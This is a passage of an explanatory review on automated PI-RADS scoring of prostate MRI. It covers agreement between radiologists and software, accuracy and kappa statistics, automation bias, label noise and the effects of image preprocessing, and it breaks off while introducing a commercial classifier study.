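# Automated PI-RADS scoring of prostate MRI: agreement with radiologists, errors and automation bias

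## PI-RADS scores, reader agreement and automation bias

The Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS) is a scale from 1 to 5 on which radiologists rate how likely a finding on a prostate MRI is to be clinically significant cancer. Most studies define clinically significant cancer as a Gleason score of 3+4 or higher. Pathologists assign the Gleason score from how the tumour looks under a microscope and also express it as a grade group from 1 to 5, where 3+4 is grade group 2. Grade group 1 tumours are common and rarely kill, and doctors usually monitor them instead of treating them. Companies and research groups have built software that gives a scan a PI-RADS category or a similar risk score. Some of this software works alone, while some shows its output to a radiologist, who makes the final decision. Seeing the output may make that decision more or less accurate.

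Most men who have a prostate MRI have it because a blood test showed a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate makes, or because a doctor felt something suspicious on rectal examination. Benign enlargement and inflammation also raise PSA, so many men with a raised level have no clinically significant cancer. The next step used to be a systematic biopsy, which takes ten to twelve needle cores from across the gland in a fixed pattern. This can miss a tumour, and it finds many grade group 1 cancers that a man might be better off not knowing about.

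An MRI lets urologists spare some men a biopsy and target the biopsy in others. The PRECISION trial randomised men to systematic biopsy or to MRI, with biopsy only of suspicious areas. According to the European Association of Urology (EAU) online guideline, the MRI approach found significant cancer in 12.1 percentage points more men, and grade group 1 cancer in 9% of men, compared with 22% for systematic biopsy. PRECISE, a later trial of the same design, found a smaller gain in significant cancers, of 5.2 percentage points. The current European guideline, *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer* (Cornford, Tilki and colleagues, 2026), strongly recommends MRI before biopsy whenever doctors suspect cancer confined to the prostate.

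### From image to category

T2-weighted images show anatomy, and tissue rich in fluid looks bright on them. Most prostate cancers arise in the peripheral zone, the outer part of the gland. Healthy tissue there is bright, and a tumour is dark. The transition zone, which surrounds the urethra and grows with age, is harder to read because it is filled with benign nodules, many of which are also dark.

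Diffusion-weighted images depend on how freely water molecules move. The scanner applies magnetic gradients, and a number called the b-value expresses their strength and timing. As b rises, moving water loses signal. Water in densely packed tumour moves less, so the tumour stays bright when the tissue around it fades. Bright spots can mislead, though, because some tissue is bright on these images merely for having a strong T2 signal. The apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) map deals with this by using the fall in signal between two b-values:

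ADC = ln(S₁ / S₂) / (b₂ − b₁)

where S₁ and S₂ are the signals at the lower and higher b-value. If the signal drops from 100 to 40 between b = 50 and b = 1000, the ADC is about 0.96 × 10⁻³ mm²/s. If it drops to 20, the ADC is about 1.7 × 10⁻³. Low values appear dark on the map, so a typical tumour is bright on the high-b image and dark on the ADC map.

PI-RADS version 2.1, published in 2019, is still current according to the October 2026 review *Prostate imaging scoring systems*. The radiologist first decides which zone a lesion lies in, because the zone determines which images count most. Diffusion-weighted images count most in the peripheral zone, and T2-weighted images count most in the transition zone, where the radiologist has to tell a tumour from benign nodules by shape and margin.

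| Score | Peripheral zone, on diffusion images and ADC map | Transition zone, on T2-weighted images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Normal tissue, or a round nodule with a complete capsule |
| 2 | Line- or wedge-shaped change | Mostly encapsulated nodule, uniform well-defined nodule without a capsule, or mildly dark area between nodules |
| 3 | Distinct focal change, but not marked on both images | Uneven signal with blurred margins |
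| 4 | Focus markedly dark on the ADC map and markedly bright at high b, under 15 mm | Lens-shaped or ill-defined area, uniform and moderately dark, under 15 mm |
| 5 | As 4, but 15 mm or more, or growing beyond the prostate | As 4, but 15 mm or more, or growing beyond the prostate |

The other images can then raise the score. In the transition zone, a lesion with a T2 score of 2 becomes category 3 if its diffusion score is 4 or 5, and a lesion with a T2 score of 3 becomes category 4 if its diffusion score is 5. The meta-analysis *Detection rates for prostate cancer using PI-RADS 2.1 upgrading rules* notes that the first upgrade was new in version 2.1 and the second dates from version 2.

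Multiparametric MRI includes a rapid series of images taken during the injection of a gadolinium contrast agent. These images affect the PI-RADS category only when a peripheral-zone lesion has a diffusion score of 3, which moves up to category 4 if the lesion takes up the agent early. Biparametric MRI omits the injection, so the same lesion stays in category 3. When a study compares software that uses biparametric images with a radiologist who read the multiparametric exam, their scores can therefore differ by one category even if neither made an error.

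A man's overall PI-RADS category is that of his most suspicious lesion. Size alone separates most category 4 lesions from category 5. Under the reporting guide *PI-RADS v2.1*, radiologists measure peripheral-zone lesions on the ADC map and transition-zone lesions on the T2 images. If one reader measures such a lesion at 14 mm and another at 15 mm, they put it in different categories even if they agree about everything else. The other boundaries depend on words such as "markedly" and "mildly", which radiologists apply differently. The EAU guideline rates agreement between readers as "moderate at best".

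### What each category leads to

The table combines the detection rates in the EAU guideline, taken from a meta-analysis of PI-RADS version 2.1 studies, with the March 2026 recommendations of Cornford and colleagues. PSA density is the PSA level divided by prostate volume.

| Category | Men with clinically significant cancer (95% interval) | Recommended next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% (3–12%) | No biopsy, PSA monitoring, if PSA density is below 0.20 and there is no family history |
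| 2 | 6% (3–11%) | Same as category 1 |
| 3 | 20% (15–26%) | No biopsy, PSA monitoring, if PSA density is below 0.10 and there is no family history; otherwise consider targeted biopsy |
| 4 | 55% (45–65%) | Targeted biopsy with extra cores around the lesion |
| 5 | 83% (78–88%) | Same as category 4 |

PSA density divides PSA by prostate volume to correct for the extra PSA that a large benign prostate makes. A man with a PSA of 6 ng/mL has a density of 0.15 if his prostate is 40 mL and 0.075 if it is 80 mL. In category 3, that difference can decide whether he has a biopsy. Pooled data on men having a first biopsy, reproduced in the EAU guideline, show significant cancer in 3 of 74 category 3 men with a density under 0.10, 11 of 88 between 0.10 and 0.15, and 27 of 92 above that. These counts are small, but *The effects of prostate volume and PI-RADS category on optimal PSA-density thresholds*,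 a separate 2026 analysis, found a similar pattern, with significant cancer in 2.8% of category 3 men below a density of 0.12 and 26.4% of those at or above it.

Doctors have not settled on one rule for when to biopsy. Cornford and colleagues rate all the category-based biopsy recommendations as weak. *Early Activation of a Multilevel Prostate Cancer Screening Model* describes a screening programme in Lombardy that uses the same density cut-offs. For a man in category 3 with a density of 0.10 or more, the programme treats biopsy as indicated, whereas the European guideline only asks doctors to consider it. Ponsiglione, Schoots and Padhani (2026), in *The evolving PI-RADS paradigm*, announce a "PI-RADS Pathway 2026" that would standardise these decisions internationally.

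Some disagreements over a score therefore matter much more than others. Changing a man's score from 4 to 5 rarely alters whether he has a biopsy, but changing it from 2 to 4 nearly always does. The effect of a change into or out of category 3 depends on his PSA density. A score that is too low can leave a dangerous tumour unsampled, while one that is too high exposes a man to the discomfort of a biopsy, a small risk of infection and the chance of a grade group 1 diagnosis that he then has to live with.

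### Measures of accuracy

Take 100 imaginary men who have had an MRI and a biopsy, 30 of whom turn out to have clinically significant cancer.

| PI-RADS category | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| All | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Suppose a hospital scans 100 men, 30 of whom have cancer, and treats categories 4 and 5 as positive. Sensitivity is the share of men with cancer who test positive, 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of men without cancer who test negative, 56 of 70, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of men with a positive scan who have cancer, 24 of 38, or 63%. Negative predictive value is the share of men with a negative scan who do not have cancer, 56 of 62, or 90%.

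If the hospital also counts category 3 as positive, sensitivity rises to 93% and specificity falls to 57%. It finds four more cancers and sends 16 more men without cancer to biopsy. Real data show the same trade-off. In pooled studies that the EAU guideline cites, limiting biopsy to category 3 and above would have avoided 30% of biopsies and missed 11% of significant cancers. Limiting it to category 4 and above would have avoided 59% and missed 28%. Software that appears more sensitive but less specific than a radiologist may therefore be using a lower threshold rather than distinguishing cancer more accurately.

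The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. If every man with cancer is paired with every man without it, the AUROC is the proportion of pairs in which the man with cancer has the higher score, counting a tie as half. The table gives 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs. The man with cancer scores higher in 1,644 of them and ties in 300, so the AUROC is (1,644 + 150) / 2,100, or about 0.85. Random scoring would give about 0.5. A five-point scale produces many ties and a 100-point software score very few, which can slightly favour the software in a comparison. The AUROC alone does not show how many men would have a biopsy.

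Predictive values also depend on how common cancer is among the men scanned. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% but only 10% of men have cancer, testing 1,000 men finds 80 cancers and raises 180 false alarms. The positive predictive value drops from 63% to 31%, while the negative predictive value rises to 97%. In *Diagnostic performance benchmarks of MRI for prostate cancer*, Bao, Su and colleagues (2026) collected results for 20,429 men at nine Chinese institutions, where the rate of significant cancer ranged from 23.7% to 57.5%. By their counts, 45% of category 4 men at Peking University First Hospital had prostate cancer of any grade, compared with 81% at Zhejiang Cancer Hospital, so a category 4 score does not carry the same risk everywhere. Differences in scanners, readers and the selection of men for biopsy probably contribute to that gap, along with prevalence.

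All of these measures need a reference standard, a way to establish which men have cancer. Biopsy is the usual one, though it misses some tumours, and men with low scores often never have a biopsy. Other studies treat the radiologist's report as the truth. In those studies, "sensitivity" means the share of the radiologist's positive cases that the software also marked as positive, which is a form of agreement. If the software correctly disagrees with the radiologist, the study counts it as an error.

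### Kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of patients to whom two readers give the same result. It flatters readers who would often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two readers would reach if each kept their own rate of positive calls but handed them out at random.

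Suppose two readers judge 100 scans as positive or negative. They both call 40 positive and 30 negative, so they agree on 70%. Of the other 30, the first reader alone calls 15 positive and the second reader alone calls the other 15 positive. Each reader therefore calls 55 scans positive and 45 negative. By chance, they would both say positive in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of cases and both say negative in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, for a total of 50.5%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / 0.495, or about 0.39.

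If both readers instead agree on 5 positive scans and 65 negative ones, with the same 15/15 split in their disagreements, agreement is still 70%. Each reader calls only 20 scans positive, so chance agreement rises to 0.20² + 0.80² = 68%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.06.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40 | 5 |
| Both negative | 30 | 65 |
| Only one positive | 30 | 30 |
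| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 50.5% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement. In the second pair, at least one reader suspected cancer in 35 men, and they agreed on only 5 of them. In the first pair, they agreed on 40 of 70. Still, the two pairs may be equally skilled but have seen different patients. Kappa tends to be lower in a screening population, where few scans are suspicious, than in a referral clinic.

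Plain Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale with linear weights, scores one category apart get 0.75 of the credit for full agreement, and scores two apart get 0.5. Quadratic weights give more credit, about 0.94 and 0.75. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more readers. For each patient, it takes the share of reader pairs that agree, so if four of five readers say positive and one says negative, 6 of the 10 pairs agree. It averages these shares over patients and corrects for chance using the group's pooled rate of each answer.

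A weighted kappa of 0.6 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.4 do not show that the first set of readers agreed better, because the two statistics may give different credit for near misses and cover different patients. Even a single study can produce quite different values from the same lesions. In *Deep-learning computer-aided detection and classification of prostate lesions on biparametric MRI*, Jain, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) compared software with radiology reports on lesions that both had found. The linearly weighted kappa was 0.56 for categories 3, 4 and 5, but fell to 0.41 when they merged 4 and 5. Merging can only remove disagreements, because a 4 against a 5 now counts as a match. But it also raises the agreement expected by chance, and it no longer gives credit when software and radiologist agreed on which lesions were 4s and which were 5s.

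Labels such as "fair" and "moderate" are also conventions. Jain and colleagues use "moderate" for kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60. No type of kappa measures whether readers are right, and two readers who tend to make the same mistakes can agree very well.

### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias means accepting a wrong automated output when one's own judgement or the evidence would have given the right answer. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, the reader acts on a false alarm. For example, the software marks a benign nodule as category 4, a radiologist who would have scored it 2 reports a 4, and the man has a needless biopsy. In an error of omission, the software fails to mark a tumour, and the radiologist misses it too, though they would have found it unaided. In under-reliance, the opposite failure, the reader rejects a correct output and keeps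 a wrong judgement.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a continuum from calibrated to uncalibrated reliance, rather than two types of doctor. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms a view first, treats the software's output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician defers to it when they disagree. To place a group of radiologists on this continuum, a study has to record each reader's judgement before seeing the output, the output itself, the reader's final decision and the true diagnosis.

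The first, second and fourth of those sort every reading into one of four cells. The final decision shows what the reader did there.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right at first | Both right. Nothing to correct; a switch to a wrong answer would go against the AI. | Switching is a harmful change and the mark of automation bias. Holding firm is correct. |
| Reader wrong at first | Switching is a corrective change. Holding firm is under-reliance. | Both wrong. The output may reinforce the error, but it did not replace a right answer. |

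The most informative cases are those where the reader and the AI disagree, and overall accuracy can hide how the reader handles them. Suppose two radiologists each get 75 of 100 readings right before seeing the AI's answers. For each radiologist, the AI is wrong on 10 of those 75 and right on 15 of the other 25. The first radiologist switches to the AI's answer in 6 of the 10 and 9 of the 15, and ends with 78 right. The second switches in none of the 10 and only 3 of the 15, and also ends with 78. The first follows the AI 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, while the second rejects every wrong suggestion but also 12 correct ones. They would need opposite advice, but a study that reported only the rise from 75% to 78% would not show the difference. A reader who accepted only the correct suggestions would get 90 right.

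A changed score is therefore not in itself evidence of automation bias. The change may be a correction, or it may have little to do with the software, since radiologists who read the same scan twice do not always give the same score. The fair comparison is a second reading without AI. A harmful change does not always show poor judgement either. If a tool is right more often than the reader on a certain kind of lesion, it is sensible to defer to it on those lesions, even though doing so will sometimes lead to an error. Switching just as readily when the image plainly contradicts the output would suggest poor judgement.

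PI-RADS scores are hard to mark as right or wrong because each category expresses a level of risk. About one in five men in category 3 has significant cancer, so a radiologist can apply the rules perfectly and still appear wrong after the biopsy. Whether a score counts as correct also depends on the study's cut-off. For a man with cancer, a score of 3 is correct if the study counts 3 and above as positive, but wrong if it counts only 4 and above.

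The way a study shows the AI's output to radiologists also limits what it can find. If they score the scan before seeing the output, researchers can record their initial judgement directly. But the radiologists have already searched the whole gland by then, so this design is poor at showing whether the software would have cut their search short. If they see the output from the start, as they often would in a clinic, researchers have to estimate their initial judgement from a separate unaided reading, usually after a washout period of some weeks so that readers forget the scan. Part of any difference between the two readings is then due to the radiologists' ordinary inconsistency.

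## Disagreement among radiologists and the models trained on their scores

Researchers usually train PI-RADS scoring software on radiologists' scores, and often test it against such scores too. When radiologists disagree about a lesion, the software has no single correct score to learn from.

### Agreement between readers and on a second reading

Smith, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Intra and Inter-Reader Reproducibility of PI-RADSv2*, asked four radiologists from hospitals in Egypt, Singapore, Britain and Brazil to score 205 lesions in 102 men who had never had a biopsy. The readers used PI-RADS version 2, the predecessor of version 2.1. Another radiologist had already found the lesions, and the readers received screenshots showing their locations, so they only had to score them. On average, two readers gave a lesion the same category 46% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.24.

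At least four weeks later, the readers scored the same lesions again in a new random order. Each reader gave the same category as before for 60% to 77% of lesions, with kappas from 0.43 to 0.67. Two measurements of the same lesion could also be expected to differ by up to 4.8 mm, enough for a 12 mm lesion to be measured as 15 mm and move from category 4 to category 5.

Every lesion in this study had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, yet 121 of the 205 were benign. The study included no obviously normal scans, on which readers would have agreed easily, and this probably lowered the kappa.

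In a second 2019 study, *Interreader Variability of Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System Version 2* (Greer, Shih and colleagues), nine radiologists from eight institutions had to find the lesions themselves. Each read about 58 scans from a pool of 163 men. Surgeons had removed the prostates of 110 of these men, so a pathologist could map every tumour. The other 53 had a normal MRI and no cancer on biopsy.

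The readers were good at finding the main tumour, meaning the one with the highest grade, or the largest if grades were equal. If one reader marked it, a second reader also marked it 87% of the time. For all marked lesions, including false alarms, the figure was only 57%. When two readers both marked a main tumour, they gave it the same category in 68% of cases, with a kappa of 0.42. That kappa excludes lesions that only one reader marked, so their reports on a whole scan would have differed more than this value indicates. Greer and colleagues also note that men who have surgery may have tumours that are easier to see.

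Agreement between radiologists using PI-RADS version 2.1 varies across studies. The meta-analysis *Inter-reader agreement of the prostate imaging reporting and data system version v2.1* found substantial agreement, but no statistically significant improvement over version 2. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, expert reviewers disagreed on the exact category in 47 of 200 scans (kappa 0.67), and on whether the scan belonged in category 3 or above in 38.

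Three radiologists in *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* agreed even more closely, with a kappa of 0.75, but their accuracy differed considerably. When category 3 and above counted as positive, all three caught at least 95% of the significant cancers. One reader correctly cleared 20% of the men without significant cancer, another 30% and the third 46%.

The widest recent test of ordinary practice, *An online national quality assessment survey of prostate MRI reading* (Wallström, Thimansson and colleagues, 2024), sent ten biparametric scans to radiologists across Sweden and compared their version 2.1 scores with the consensus of three experts. Forty-three radiologists from 17 departments read at least seven of the scans. Their median weighted kappa against the experts was 0.53, and half of them fell between 0.48 and 0.62. With only ten scans, each reader's kappa is very imprecise, but more than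 40 people scored each scan, so the results show clearly which scans they disagreed on.

### Category 3, the transition zone and experience

The participants disagreed most about the scans in category 3. The Swedish experts had put four of the ten scans in this category, and between 33% and 52% of the participants gave those four the same score. One of the four showed a transition-zone lesion in a man with a PSA density of 0.06, whose biopsy was benign. Eleven readers scored it 1 or 2, sixteen scored it 3, fifteen scored it 4 and two scored it 5. Swedish guidelines at the time recommended a biopsy for categories 4 and 5, and for category 3 only if PSA density was at least 0.15. Seventeen of the 44 readers would therefore have sent this man for a biopsy.

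The earlier studies also found weak agreement on category 3. In the first round of Smith and colleagues' study, at least one of the four readers gave a 3 to 102 lesions, but three or more readers agreed on that score for only nine. For category 4, three or more agreed on 47 of 145 lesions. Greer and colleagues reported agreement of 21% for category 3 and 67% for category 4. Category 3 is in the middle of the scale, so readers can score a doubtful lesion either higher or lower. In the Smith study, one cancer of Gleason score 3+4 received two 2s, four 3s and two 4s in eight readings. It was moderately to markedly bright on the high-b image, but only mildly to moderately dark on the ADC map.

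Disagreement about category 3 matters more because the next step often depends on PSA density, which is PSA divided by prostate volume, and radiologists also measure volume differently. For one man in the Swedish survey with a PSA of 5.6 ng/mL, readers reported volumes from 40 to 107 mL. His density could therefore have been anywhere from 0.05 to 0.14, a range that includes the 0.10 cut-off European guidelines now apply to category 3. Most readers scored his scan a 4, so the disagreement about volume made no difference for him.

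Transition-zone lesions are the other common source of disagreement. In Greer and colleagues' study, when one reader scored such a lesion 4 on the T2-weighted images, a second reader agreed 25% of the time. In the Smith study, the two most experienced readers agreed with each other more than the other two did in the peripheral zone (kappa 0.43 against 0.23), but not in the transition zone (0.26 against 0.27). One of the experts had a kappa of only 0.32 with their own earlier transition-zone scores. These figures are rough because the study had only 49 transition-zone lesions. *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* found slightly higher agreement in the transition zone than in the peripheral zone, but Ponsiglione and colleagues' review still lists the transition zone as an area of significant discrepancies.

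In Greer and colleagues' study, specificity did not rise steadily with readers' experience. The three most experienced readers cleared 84% of men without cancer, the three least experienced cleared 64%, and the three in between cleared 46%. All three groups found over 90% of the men with cancer. With only three readers in each group, one reader who suspects cancer too often can shift the group's specificity. The men without cancer were included because an earlier radiologist saw nothing on their scans, so specificity here partly measures agreement with that radiologist.

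In the Swedish survey, the readers who agreed least with the experts included specialists who reported up to 599 scans a year, while others with similar workloads agreed with the experts well. Only nine of the 43 readers had ever compared more than 50 of their readings with biopsy results. Radiologists may improve little from reading many scans if they rarely learn what the biopsies found. The trainees in *Prostate MRI learning curves*, however, improved rapidly over their first 50 scans, and urology trainees with no background in imaging mostly kept pace with radiology trainees.

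### The same category from different readers

If radiologists apply the scale differently, the same category carries a different risk depending on who assigned it. *Variability of the Positive Predictive Value of PI-RADS for Prostate MRI* (Westphalen, McCulloch and colleagues, 2020) reports biopsy results for 5,082 lesions in 3,449 men at 26 centres, most of them in the United States. The table gives the paper's overall estimate for each category and the interquartile range across centres. The percentages refer to lesions, not men.

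| Category | Lesions with significant cancer | Middle half of centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0–14% |
| 3 | 15% | 10–26% |
| 4 | 39% | 25–55% |
| 5 | 72% | 61–82% |

At a quarter of the centres, 25% or fewer of the category 4 lesions were significant cancers, while at another quarter, 26% or more of the category 3 lesions were. A 3 at one hospital can therefore carry as high a risk of significant cancer as a 4 at another. Differences between radiologists explain only part of this variation. Some centres contributed very few men (the smallest sent 13), and the centres differed in their patients and in how accurately their biopsies hit the lesion. The variation persisted when Westphalen and colleagues separated men by whether they had had a previous biopsy. In newer Chinese data from Bao and colleagues, specificity varied between centres far more than chance would explain.

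Two Swedish screening programmes allow a cleaner test because a central panel reread the same scans. According to *A Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Assessment and Biopsy Outcomes*, local radiologists gave category 4 to 18% of the 50-year-old men scanned in Skåne and 5% of those in Västra Götaland. On central review, the figures were 7.6% and 7.8%. The regional gap therefore came from how the local radiologists scored the scans, not from differences between the men. The largest centre in Skåne put 26 of 108 scans in category 4, and 17 of those 26 men had benign biopsies.

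Central review also raised the share of positive scans that turned out to show significant cancer from 57% to 83%, in an analysis that excluded the reviewers' own hospitals. A stricter reader usually gets a higher share but sometimes misses more cancers, so the increase alone does not prove that the panel read the scans better.

Individual radiologists' scoring habits are easiest to see when they all score the same men. In *Accuracy, intra-, and inter-radiologist variability of PI-RADS v2.1 scoring* (Ren, Peng and colleagues, 2025), six radiologists from five hospitals scored MRI scans of 164 men twice, a month apart, after one senior colleague had trained them all. The table pools the two rounds and counts categories 4 and 5 as positive.

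| Reader | Readings in category 3 | Cancer among those | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8% | 92% | 81% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% | 82% | 92% |
| 3 | 9% | 39% | 77% | 86% |
| 4 | 26% | 10% | 89% | 75% |
| 5 | 21% | 26% | 68% | 92% |
| 6 | 22% | 16% | 82% | 87% |

Readers 1 and 3 used the scale differently, but each was fairly consistent, with weighted kappas of 0.73 and 0.67 between their own two rounds. Reader 1 used category 3 often, mostly for benign findings. Reader 3 used it a third as often, and almost four in ten of the men Reader 3 placed in that category had significant cancer.

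### Learning from a radiologist's scores

The first well-known attempt to automate the score ran into all of these problems. Sanford, Harmon and Turkbey (2020), in *Deep-Learning-Based Artificial Intelligence for PI-RADS Classification*, used scans of 687 men from their own institution and a public collection. A radiologist outlined each lesion. The team cropped a box around it on the T2-weighted image, the ADC map and the high-b image, stacked the three crops, and trained a neural network to predict the radiologist's category. Like the readers in the Smith study, the network scored lesions that had already been located.

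For 1,034 lesions, the kappa between the network and an expert radiologist was 0.40. The two most experienced readers in the Smith study also had a kappa of 0.40 with each other, and gave the same category to 61% of lesions. By this measure, the network differed from its expert about as much as one expert differs from another. However, the two comparisons used different lesions, and kappa does not show which lesions caused the disagreement. Two experts tend to disagree on borderline cases. A network might reach the same kappa by getting some borderline cases right and some clear ones wrong, which would be much worse for patients.

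Sanford and colleagues therefore also looked at 86 men who had a targeted biopsy, and found that the rate of significant cancer in each category did not differ significantly between the network's scores and the radiologist's. This is weak evidence that the two were equally good, because a sample of that size could miss large differences. If the men had been spread evenly over categories 2 to 5, each category would have had about 21, and a cancer rate of 50% among 21 men has a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 71%.

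Inconsistent scores, which researchers call label noise, limit how closely a model trained on them can match the radiologist. Suppose a radiologist scores 60% of similar borderline lesions 3 and the other 40% 4, with no visible reason for the difference. Two of this radiologist's own readings of such a lesion would match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would always predict 3 and would match the radiologist 60% of the time. The other 40% would count as the model's errors, and more training would not reduce them.

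With enough scans, a model can average out random noise in a radiologist's scores, but not the radiologist's habits. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the radiologist's score, regardless of whether the lesion was cancer. If the radiologist routinely scores blurred transition-zone nodules as 4, the network learns to do so too. A model trained only on Ren and colleagues' Reader 1 would probably put many men in category 3, few of them with cancer, while one trained only on Reader 3 would probably put few men there, many of them with cancer. Each model could still agree well with the radiologist it was trained on. A hospital that followed the usual advice for category 3, which assumes a cancer risk of about one in five, would do too many biopsies with the first model and too few with the second.

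Language models can also assign a PI-RADS category from the text of a radiology report. This differs from scoring the images because the radiologist has already found the lesion and judged whether it is "markedly" or "mildly" dark, and the model only applies the PI-RADS rules to that description. Close agreement with the radiologist's category would mainly show that the report was internally consistent. The model could not detect a tumour that the radiologist overlooked, because the report would not mention it.

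### Adding the prostate's zones

More recent models start from the whole scan instead of an outlined lesion. *Improving PI-RADS Prediction and Prostate Cancer Detection from Multiparametric MRI* (Park, Heintz and colleagues, November 2026) describes models developed on 13,473 examinations, each with a single category for the patient. The rules for scoring a lesion depend on its zone, but most models receive only the images and must infer the anatomy from them. Park and colleagues used a separate network to outline the zones on the T2-weighted images and gave the model these outlines, or masks, as extra input.

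Masks separating the peripheral zone from the rest of the gland raised the best model's quadratically weighted kappa against the radiologists' scores from 0.471 to 0.511. A finer map of five regions gave 0.488. This fits the way radiologists score, since the main division in the PI-RADS rules is between the peripheral and transition zones. The gain of 0.04 was statistically significant, but most of the disagreement remained. The 0.511 can't be compared directly with Sanford and colleagues' 0.40, because quadratic weights penalize near misses only lightly and scoring a whole scan is a different task from scoring an outlined lesion.

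The overall kappa also does not show that the best model rarely predicted categories 1 and 4 correctly. Results were lower on two outside collections, even after further training on each, with highest kappas of 0.231 and 0.368. These collections were small, and the test included only categories 3 to 5, which excluded the normal scans where agreement is easier.

The automated scores looked better against biopsy results than their kappas would suggest. The radiologists' categories had an AUROC of 0.711 for significant cancer, and the best set of automated scores had 0.729, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Park and colleagues then rescaled the radiologist's category to run from 0 to 1, so that a 4 became 0.75, and averaged it with the model's probability that the scan belonged in category 3 or above. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.756, significantly higher than that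 of the radiologists alone.

A model trained only to imitate radiologists can therefore still add information to a radiologist's score. One likely reason is that it has learned from thousands of reports, so its output reflects how radiologists usually score such a scan, without the individual reader's mistakes. The output is also a continuous number, which can separate two men whom a radiologist has put in the same category.

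Park and colleagues also trained models to predict cancer directly, and the best of these had an AUROC of 0.809. This figure cannot be fairly compared with 0.711, because men in categories 1 and 2 were labelled as free of cancer for that task, so the labels depended partly on the radiologists' own scores. The two results may also come from different sets of men.

### Distorted images and rare high scores

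A model also depends on the quality of the images it receives. Diffusion-weighted images of the prostate are often distorted because the scanner uses the magnetic field to locate tissue, and air in the rectum disturbs the field nearby. Tissue next to the air then appears shifted forwards or backwards. As a result, a lesion in the peripheral zone, which lies against the rectum, may appear in one place on the T2-weighted image and in another on the ADC map.

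In *Diffusion MRI preprocessing affects ADC estimation and automatic PI-RADS v2.1 classification*, Kanakis, Perslev and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of cleaning up diffusion images with software before analysis. They used 268 scans from fastMRI, a public collection that includes the scanner's raw data. They removed random noise, then removed ripples that form at sharp edges, and finally corrected distortion by warping the diffusion images to line up with the T2-weighted ones. After the first two steps, the average ADC values of the slices had a correlation of about 0.99 with the originals. Correcting the distortion lowered the correlation to about 0.90.

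The team then trained the same network, with the same settings, on four versions of the images. The network sorted single slices into three classes, for categories 1–2, 3 and 4–5. The classes were severely imbalanced, with about 93% of slices in the lowest, because a tumour appears on only a few of the slices through a prostate. A network that put every slice in that class would be right about 93% of the time but would never find a cancer, and ordinary training tends to produce this result.

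Kanakis and colleagues countered this by showing the network more examples of the classes it was missing and by using focal loss, which reduces the penalty for slices the network already classifies correctly and confidently. The reduction keeps thousands of easy slices from outweighing the few difficult ones. The ordinary penalty for a slice is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right class. Focal loss multiplies it by (1 − p)^γ, with γ often set to 2. At that setting, the penalty for an easy normal slice with p = 0.9 falls to a hundredth, from 0.105 to 0.001, while the penalty for a tumour slice with p = 0.3 falls by only about half, from 1.20 to 0.59.

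The remedies only partly worked. The team assessed each patient by averaging the network's probabilities over his slices and comparing the average with his highest-scoring slice.

| Images | Category 3 patients found | Category 4–5 patients found | Specificity for 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 33% | 13% | 95% |
| Noise removed | 36% | 37% | 81% |
| Noise and ripples removed | 24% | 25% | 85% |
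| Distortion corrected as well | 44% | 31% | 84% |

Every version missed most of the patients in categories 4 and 5. Averaging scores across slices probably contributed, since a tumour visible on three slices out of 25 has little effect on the mean. Using the highest slice score instead produced too many false alarms.

Correcting the distortion raised sensitivity in both groups compared with the previous step, and it gave the highest patient-level AUROC for all three classes. Kanakis and colleagues conclude that the fully processed images are best for high-risk cases, but in their results, removing noise alone gave higher sensitivity for category 4–5 patients. Neither ranking is reliable, because the test set held about 54 men and the sensitivities varied by 10 to 24 percentage points between random splits of these men. The significance tests compared 1,000 such splits, which all reuse the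 same men and so make chance differences look more reliable than they are.

The processing also affected the network's confidence in its wrong answers. Confidence in misses was highest for the network trained on unprocessed images and generally lowest for the one trained on fully corrected images. A hospital that sent only uncertain cases to a radiologist for a closer look would overlook the confident misses. Even with full correction, when the network missed a category 4–5 patient, it gave its wrong answer an average probability of 75%, so a hospital would need to require high confidence before skipping review to catch such cases.

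## A commercial PI-RADS classifier compared with radiology reports in New York

MR Prostate AI, developed by the MRI scanner manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, finds lesions on a biparametric scan and gives each one a PI-RADS category. Jain and colleagues ran it on the scans of 442 consecutive patients with suspected prostate cancer at Mount Sinai in New York and compared the results with the existing radiology reports. The patients had their scans between July and September 2022, and seven specialist radiologists with 5 to 20 years of experience wrote the reports. Two of the paper's authors work for Siemens, and the hospital obtained the software through a research agreement with the company.

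An MRI fellow worked out a biparametric category for each lesion from the T2 and diffusion scores in the report. This removed the one-category difference that can arise when a radiologist has contrast images and the software does not. The team used research version 1.3.4 of the software without retraining it. Siemens had trained it on 3,087 scans from seven European and Asian institutions, so the New York scans were not in its training data.

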